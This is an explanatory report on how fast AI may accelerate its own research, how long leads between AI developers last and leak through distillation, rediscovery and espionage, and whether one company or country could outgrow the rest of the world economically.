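A post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year while effective research labour grows 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. If hardware is responsible for most of the improvement, AI labour alone would achieve much less. Since both inputs have grown together, historical data alone can't show how much each contributes. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover.

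### How much does AI speed up research today?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to the threshold at which progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Reaching the threshold would require each extra point to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9 percent.

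However, this calculation assumes that software improves threefold a year. If it improves tenfold while research effort grows at the same rate as before, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers surveyed in early 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point. People can also misjudge their own productivity, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers slower.

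Even a real fourfold gain in staff productivity would not make research four times as fast, because experiments still take time and chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. Because these estimates differ so much, even a perfect measure of staff productivity would not tell a company how much AI had sped up its research.

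Companies also publish figures on how much work AI does for them. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

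These figures measure how quickly companies have handed work to AI, but not how much faster the research goes. AI makes code easier to produce, so people use it to write a lot of code they otherwise wouldn't have bothered to write. Redwood Research has guessed that if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers might be less than twice as productive.

Experiments with AI agents are better evidence of what AI can do in research by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced the results of research papers about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the same test fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared how well AI and its own researchers decide what to do next in a project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some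 debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

AI models are improving faster, as we would expect if AI were greatly speeding up its own development, but the speedup may have another cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, well before AI wrote much of Anthropic's code. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

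Anthropic's own models improved faster still in early 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports the company's estimates that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it changed with Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends heavily on one model, Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6. The difference matters for safety rules as well as forecasts because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).

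Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### What faster research is worth to a leader

An explosion in AI research would not necessarily leave one project far ahead. Suppose a leader's software is 1.5 times as good as a follower's, they have equal computing power, and each uses only its own AI for research. With f at 0.5 and s at 0.6, the leader's software improves 4 percent faster than the follower's, and even slow leaks could cancel that advantage. With f at 0.25, the leader's software improves 6 percent more slowly, and the follower gradually catches up without copying anything.

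If the leader sells its research AI, the follower can have as much research labour as the leader. The follower also has easier improvements left to find, because its software is worse. With f at 0.5, the follower's software then improves 22 percent faster than the leader's.

A leader that sells its best AI to the follower can still stay ahead if it has more computing power. A project with twice as many chips for research improves the same software about 1.5 times as fast. If it sells its best AI to the follower, its software settles at about 2.3 times the quality of the follower's. So feedback widens the gap only if the leader keeps its research AI private or has more computing power to run it. Keeping the AI private helps only slightly when f + s is barely above 1.

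A lead in AI research may also cover fewer kinds of work than it appears to. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks where it can check its results quickly, such as writing code and tuning algorithms. Those gains might not make it much better at work where results are slow or hard to judge. If AI improves only some of the steps in training a model, the other steps can also hold back the research itself.

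For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers from companies, universities and other organisations what AI companies would do with AI that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. Twelve of the 25 mentioned the danger of helping competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips used to serve customers cannot be used for research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace researchers who would cost $1 million. Ten mentioned financial pressure to release the AI, and the founder of a startup said that AI companies must keep showing revenue growth to raise another $20 billion every year.

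A leader could speed up its research more by selling its AI and spending the revenue on chips than by keeping the AI private. In the example with a 1.5-fold lead and f at 0.5, a leader that keeps its AI private improves 4 percent faster than the follower. If it sells the AI and the income pays for twice as many research chips, it improves 24 percent faster, even though the follower now uses the same AI. This advantage would fade as the lead approached 2.3-fold, and the follower might buy more chips too.

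## How much do leading AI projects keep private, and how long do their leads last?

The value of a private AI model depends on how much better it is than anything competitors can buy, copy or build. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but for unreleased models they depend on interviews, leaks to journalists and the few results that companies choose to show.

### What companies stopped publishing

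OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 gave the model's size and described the training data. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the hardware, computing power and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". A speaker on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, later said that AI work had become "closed-door research" as it grew more valuable.

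Google has also become more careful about publishing since it released the Transformer paper. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind would hold back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. Leads between AI developers often last about that long, so a rival who waits for the paper may get the method only after the leader has had most of the benefit.

Other developers still publish a lot. The Chinese company DeepSeek has described several of its methods for saving memory and computing power, and anyone can use them, including OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the big companies still follow the academic literature.

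### Models that stay inside

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) was the first long study of how companies might govern AI that only their own staff can use. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps to keep some internal for their whole useful lives. They argue mainly from incentives. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so automating their work is profitable, and it helps the leading company most. But they had no figures on how far internal models were ahead of released ones. They quote the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, which concluded that very little was publicly known about internal deployment.

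According to the ChinaTalk speaker, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, so the company had it for about seven months before the public did. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the release.

Many researchers expect longer gaps. Of the 20 who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep research-capable AI internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. One participant described a company training a large model, keeping it internal, and selling cheaper models trained on its outputs. The interviewers invited 182 people, of whom 25 accepted, and only seven of those worked at a leading AI company at the time. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, collected predictions of what companies would do rather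 than reports of what they had done.

A year later, some of this seems to have happened. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that the models had advanced rapidly in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. Some people at the companies were discussing whether to reserve future top models for internal use, and others were discussing whether to train new ones at all.

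Mills does not measure the gap, and the sources are anonymous, but some evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. These results are good evidence that each company's staff had better AI than its customers. They are much weaker evidence that either company was ahead of the other, since both had strong unreleased models.

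### Secrecy for profit and delay for safety

A company may withhold a model to stay ahead, or because it can't yet make the model safe. Commercial secrets are usually methods, and the company has no reason to reveal them while secrecy still helps it. A safety delay restricts access to a model and should end once the safeguards work.

In February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger and larger versions over the year and the full one in November. By then, two graduate students had already trained and released their own copy. With GPT-4, OpenAI sold access to the model but kept its methods secret.

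Safety and competitive motives for secrecy often go together. Six of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to restrict access for security reasons, which included both distrust of other people's intentions and fear that rivals would copy the model. An executive who holds a model back for safety also keeps it from competitors, whether or not that was the aim.

A safety delay adds to a company's lead only if the company's own researchers keep using the model, because the delay then slows down customers and rivals but not the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. Such a delay is hard to explain as a trick to stay ahead, because Anthropic's researchers had to wait for the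 model too.

Commercial pressure doesn't always favour secrecy. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety by releasing models too early.

### How far behind are the followers?

Several organisations have estimated how many months other developers take to match the best released models. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

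This test is generous to the open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Because the uncertainties are several points, Kimi K2.6 may count as level under the generous test, though not under the strict one.

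The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the estimate of four months is probably low.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the chance that the model solves the task is

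p = 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)).

CAISI (2026) estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 tests, using a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success on a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek's lag at about eight months.

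Two other estimates are narrower. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers hacking. The institute gave models 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which use private data.

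| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese behind American models, average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 behind American models, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight behind closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
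| *How far behind are open models?* | The same, private tests | 8–10 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight behind closed models at hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |

The two comparisons overlap a lot because most of the best open-weight models come from China. They differ on whether the gap is closing. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so the followers have narrowed that gap. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at six to seven months in October 2026, and Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months in 2025 to four in 2026.

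By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has closed almost completely. A model can be months behind and still score nearly as well, especially on tests that have become easy. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one mathematics competition, against 100 percent for GPT-5.5. On a test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

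### Why public tests can miss a lead

The programming test was one of two that CAISI described as held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on the questions. The other, a set of abstract puzzles, also showed a large gap, with DeepSeek's model scoring 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scoring 79 percent. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model appeared only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it could not have selected tests based on how poorly DeepSeek's model did.

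Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a well-known test, which raises its score more than its general ability. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its main index to base 60 percent of it on private questions or answers. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one went from 3 points to 12. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, reports reactions to the change. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs the cloud company Snowflake, wondered whether the open models had been catching up or the old tests had leaked. Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open models, thought the old ranking had rated them too highly.

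Privacy may explain only part of the change. Artificial Analysis also added a set of scientific research tasks and a harder coding test, and the closed models may be better at those. Moonshot had also not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top "open-weight" model.

An average can also hide the abilities that matter most in a conflict. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the strongest American models. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The second result would matter more to someone who needs an attack to succeed.

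Tests of released models cannot measure unreleased ones, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The leader's true lead is longer than release dates suggest only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. Suppose a follower releases a model four months after the leader released one of the same quality. If the leader's staff had used theirs for six months before release, and the follower's staff had used theirs for one, the leader was nine months ahead. If both had waited six months, the leader was only four months ahead.

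### Close together at the top

Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer to each other than to the open-weight developers. In the October index from Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Google's best model, at 50, was closer to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, than to either of them.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed both on his blog. Because the result is so hard to prove, the same-day releases suggest that the two companies' private models are at a similar level. But one company may have had its proof for weeks and published it when the other did.

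The Remote Labor Index suggests a larger gap. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported in November that its new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent, against about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 5.5, also scored about 21 percent, and OpenAI released a newer model later that month.

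The 20-point gap equals roughly three to seven months of progress. The best score was 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025, and it rose by about 3 points a month over the next year. At that pace, gaining 20 points takes six or seven months. If the score instead doubled at regular intervals, going from 21 to 41 percent takes about three months. Either lead is useful in the market for AI workers, but one good release from a rival could end it.

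### How advances leak

Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was only about half a year behind the best American models. With so much less computing power, Zhipu AI could hardly have stayed that close without learning from the leaders.

Developers can learn from a rival's model by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to another model. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a set of difficult science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 62.1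 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.8 percent.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. It works better for particular tests than for broad knowledge, and companies still need their own trial-and-error training to build strong reasoning models. Distillation also requires access to the better model, so a leader can prevent it by no longer selling its best model, which makes it the easiest kind of leak to stop through secrecy.

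Independent rediscovery is harder to prevent. Despite limited information, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because people try much harder to do something once someone has shown it is possible. A project can avoid this effect by keeping its success secret, but then the success brings no customers or publicity.

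AI can also help people learn more from small clues. When Firefox's developers publish a security fix before users receive it, the fix hints at the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. AI might similarly help rivals reconstruct an unpublished method faster. They would have less to work from, though, because a fix points to one precise spot in a program, while a product announcement reveals much less about how to train a model.

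Published papers spread knowledge among all AI projects, and the leaders may learn as much from them as anyone. Even a perfectly described method takes time to use, because the follower has to train a new model while the leader keeps advancing. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them the work of doing research.

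Researchers who change companies also take knowledge with them, including the results of failed experiments that nobody writes up. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, describes an "exodus" of Meta's researchers to the French start-up Mistral in 2023, shortly before Meta released Llama 2. SemiAnalysis calls Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier. Meta kept what the departing researchers had taught their colleagues, so Meta and Mistral both had the knowledge.

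Researchers also move towards the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. Nobody seems to have measured how many months a typical move saves the new employer. Because researchers move in both directions, these moves probably narrow the gap between rich and poor companies less than the number of departures from the leaders would suggest.

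The public evidence on espionage is thin because successful spies keep their work secret. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but not the models themselves.

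A thief would gain far more by stealing a leading model's weights than by stealing its design. The thief could run the model immediately on any suitable chips and would almost catch up with the leader. But the thief might soon fall behind again, because the weights don't provide the training methods or staff needed to produce the next model.

The leakage formula from the discussion of hoarding uses a single rate for all these channels. A secretive leader can cut off distillation and delay its papers, but it has less control over rediscovery and employees who resign.

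### Britain's machines and the atomic bomb

Britain tried for over a century to keep its industrial skills at home. A law of 1718 forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad, and from 1774 Parliament also banned the export of textile machinery. It lifted the ban on workers' emigration in 1824 and the last bans on machinery exports in 1843.

The best-known leak came through Samuel Slater. He had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, and he sailed for America in 1789 having memorised the designs. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown had already bought some spinning machines, but nobody could get them to work properly. Slater and local craftsmen had a mill running by the end of 1790, nineteen years after Arkwright opened his first. Two decades later the Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British factories,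 memorised what he could about power looms, and had one working in Massachusetts by 1814.

Brown's idle machines suggest that the workers' knowledge, which the ban on emigration was meant to protect, was more valuable than the machines themselves. But the ban was nearly impossible to enforce, since thousands of workers knew the machines and customs officers could not detect what a passenger knew. Even so, Britain remained the world's largest producer of cotton cloth long after the bans had failed. It had the coal, ports, capital and trained workers that made the machines profitable, and these were harder to move abroad.

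The American atomic bomb project was much easier to guard because it lasted a few years and most of the workers did not know what they were making. Still, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium design in June 1945, a month before the first test. In August the American government published a general history of the project that showed other countries which approaches had worked.

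The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American one, on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test. The main obstacle had been getting nuclear material, not the design. Soviet scientists had so little uranium in 1945 that about 100 tons taken from Germany made a real difference, and they had to build reactors and plants to produce plutonium. Even with the stolen design, they took a little over two and a half years to get from their first reactor to their first bomb, as long as the Americans had taken.

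Once Slater arrived, he could build his machines from wood and iron in about a year, so Britain's lead lasted only until someone with the right knowledge left. The American lead lasted until the Soviet Union had built an industry. Both cases apply to rival AI developers, who can adopt a stolen method quickly if they already have the chips but may have to wait years if they don't.

A leader can also misjudge its own lead. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month, and the Americans learned of it only when one of their aircraft picked up radioactive dust over the Pacific.

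## Could one company or one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Measured leads between AI developers last for months. If the wider economy grew fast enough, a lead of even a few months could be worth a great deal of output. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could then outgrow everyone else economically without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

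Economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep their shares of the total, so the argument depends on superexponential growth, which Davidson expects once AI and robots can do all the work. His formula for it is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, Y(t) is its size after t years, and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. With k at 0.1 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the two economies develop like this:

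| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

The follower reaches size 2 in year 5 and size 10 in year 9, so it stays exactly five years behind. The same happens with hoarding projects when each grows only from its own stock of ideas. In both economies 1/Y falls by k every year, so the difference between their values of 1/Y stays constant. The delay is that difference divided by k, or (1 − ½)/0.1 = 5 years.

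The leader's output becomes infinite in year 5, so the formula can describe only a limited period of growth. Davidson estimates how much growth must accelerate for the argument to hold. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, an economy that is 50 percent larger than another is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as the follower. But if the leader reached the limits of its land and materials first, it could not keep growing at that pace, and the follower would start to close the gap.

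There is little sign of such growth yet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. As of 1 July 2026, the lab saw no decisive evidence of such a change.

### More than half of world output

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that the formula treats each economy as self-contained. Countries that trade supply one another with the inputs to growth, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose it stood alone with an economy of size 1, while the rest of the world formed a bloc of size 3. With k still at 0.1, after three years the US economy would have grown to 1.4 and the bloc's to 30, and the US share of world output would have fallen from 25 percent to under 5 percent.

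A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. If it starts with 3 units of output against the rest of the world's 2, it has 30 against 5 three years later, so its share rises from 60 to 86 percent. It could stop trading altogether and still outgrow the rest, which strengthens its position in negotiations because it can turn down any deal that would lower its share.

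The threshold of half of world output assumes that everyone gets the new AI at the same time and uses it equally well. A lead in AI would give the leader a larger k. Since each side's growth rate is kY, a country with a quarter of world output could pull away from a united rest of the world if its k were more than three times theirs.

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent of the total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. But Britain took four centuries, and the rest of the world still produced 92 percent at the end. Its history is weak evidence about whether a country that already produces a quarter of world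 output could grow as much relative to the others.

An alliance might outgrow the rest of the world sooner than a single country could. Davidson puts the United States at about 25 percent of world output, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. These add up to 50.5 percent, so the alliance would fall below half if Australia left.

Davidson next considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. Without ASML's chip-printing machines, for example, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the company knows before it could make more of the best chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and it could reduce the shock by withdrawing from trade gradually. He thinks a country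 might accept the loss because very fast growth would soon make up for it.

How soon an economy recovers depends on how it grows. One that doubles every year recovers from a two-thirds loss in about 19 months. In Davidson's own formula, however, a smaller economy also grows more slowly, and recovery takes nearly three years. The assumption that both sides lose the same share of their output matters more than the type of growth. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the rest of the world 40. If the leader falls to a third of its output while the others, who still have ASML, fall only to half, both sides produce 20 and the leader loses its advantage.

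### Why copying is hard to stop

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Copying helped China and Japan grow much faster than the United States for decades. A leader can try to guard its research, but anyone who buys a chip, phone or robot can take it apart.

To keep its country's share of world output from falling, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Suppose the leading country produces 60 units and the rest of the world 40. Its companies sell advanced machines abroad, which adds 10 to their own income and 10 to their customers'. What the customers learn then spreads to other foreign firms and adds another 20. The leading country's output has grown to 70, but its share has fallen from 60 to 50 percent. The companies have no reason to hold back, because they get the income while the loss of share falls on the whole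 country. In principle the government could make foreigners pay for the knowledge that spreads, but Davidson thinks this would take very impressive coordination.

He can imagine two groups trying this. A small faction that had seized control of a government might want to dominate, and could use obedient AI to enforce its restrictions. A more likely candidate is an American-led bloc that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries and extends its existing export controls on AI chips.

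Diffusion is also likely because AI labour is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside any one country. If German factories use American AI to build robots, for example, the robots start out in Germany. They then build the next generation there too, so production stays spread around the world, and the German government can tax the part in Germany. This argument does not settle whether American companies could gradually buy up the factories, or tell their AIs not to help customers copy anything.

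*The Industrial Explosion*, a paper by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that AI directing human workers, before robots replace them, would raise output about tenfold. More productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and moving more people into manual jobs would double it again. If this happened only in a country with a quarter of world output, that country would produce 10 units for every 3 produced by the rest of the world, or 77 percent of the total. But most of the world's workers live in other countries, and their employers would pay a lot for the same help. The AI companies would have to refuse most of their potential customers to give their own country such a lead.

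### How fast can factories multiply?

Davidson estimated that robots and factories would at first take about a year to double in number. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure using American government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced.

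The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this maximum rate. In an economy with a single product, it is what the capital produces in a year minus what wears out, as a share of that capital. If $100 of machines makes $90 of new machines a year and $10 of the old ones wear out, the growth rate is 0.8 a year and the stock doubles in about ten months. With many industries, calculating the rate also requires finding the mix of products that lets them all expand together. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which gives Binder's full method, finds a rate of 0.79 a year for factories that run close to an emergency schedule.

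Today's economy grows far more slowly because there are no workers to staff extra factories. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would remove the labor shortage cheaply. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would double in just over two years.

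Several things slow the growth. If new buildings take six months to become useful and equipment takes just over a month, the doubling time rises to about 13 months. If the economy reinvests only half its output, it doubles every 20 months. Oil would run short after the economy had grown to several times its size. If the economy gave up fossil fuels at today's costs, its doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

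Other changes would speed up growth, even without new inventions. Binder's central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* is a doubling time of four to eight months. Automated factories would not need offices, and they could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. They could also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers than a 2017 mill but less machinery per ton of steel. That trade-off makes sense when the workers are inexpensive robots.

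These figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The actual American economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* points out, so growth would be slower in the first years. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. One reader of the first part thought advanced chips would be a tighter bottleneck. Binder doubted this because chip factories make up a small part of the capital the economy needs, but had not yet studied the question in detail.

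Some work may resist automation, a problem Jones and Tonetti call weak links. Binder answers that the people whose jobs disappear can do the remaining work. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. A country that grew that much while other countries' output stayed the same would go from a quarter of world output to 87 percent. This answer works best for physical production, and Binder does not convert the results into GDP, which also includes services that people may always want from other people.

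Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A country that began with a quarter of the world's output would then produce 4 units for every 3 produced by the rest of the world, or 57 percent of the total, which is just enough to meet Davidson's condition. But with fixed technology the growth is exponential, so the ratio stays at 4 to 3 once the other countries also double their output every year. The leader can keep pulling away only if better technology keeps shortening the doubling time.

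In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. They also discuss whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a thirty-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is roughly how long countries have recently taken to double their output. The comparison holds only if the extra output comes from better technology. A country that doubled its output by building more of the same factories would gain no technological lead.

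### A company with a trillion dollars of factories

Davidson's appendix describes how a single company could outgrow the rest of the world in two stages. First, the company would gain a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate its own research before anyone else does, then use its superior algorithms and the investment they attract to buy most of the world's AI chips. Since AI would by then do nearly all mental work, the company would control nearly all the world's mental labour. In the second stage, it would still have to acquire more factories, robots and mines than everyone else combined before a rival caught up.

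He values the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times yearly world output. The company can't buy that much, so it has to build machines that build more machines. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before its monopoly ends. The outcome depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
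|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |
| 8 months | $2.2 trillion | 5.8 years |
| 4 months | $4.8 trillion | 2.9 years |
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |

Only the monthly doubling is fast enough for the company to outgrow the rest of the world. With Binder's shortest central estimate, a doubling time of four months, the company ends up with little more than 1 percent of what everyone else has.

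Construction time makes monthly doubling harder than it looks. In the simple model that Binder uses to show the effect of delays, capital produces a times its own value each year and new capital takes τ years to start work. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = ae^(−gτ).

If a factory takes three months to build and the company is doubling every month, its capital stock grows eightfold during construction. The existing machines therefore have to produce eight times as much as they would if new ones could start work at once, or about 5.5 times their own value every month. To double monthly, a company would need factories it could build in days or weeks.

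Davidson at first thought the company probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world, because he expected a doubling time of about a year when AI first matched human abilities. He reasoned that manufacturers learn mainly by producing. If the rest of the world got similar AI while it still owned more factories than the company, its next doubling would involve more production than the company had ever done. The rest of the world would then learn more, improve its machines faster and stay ahead.

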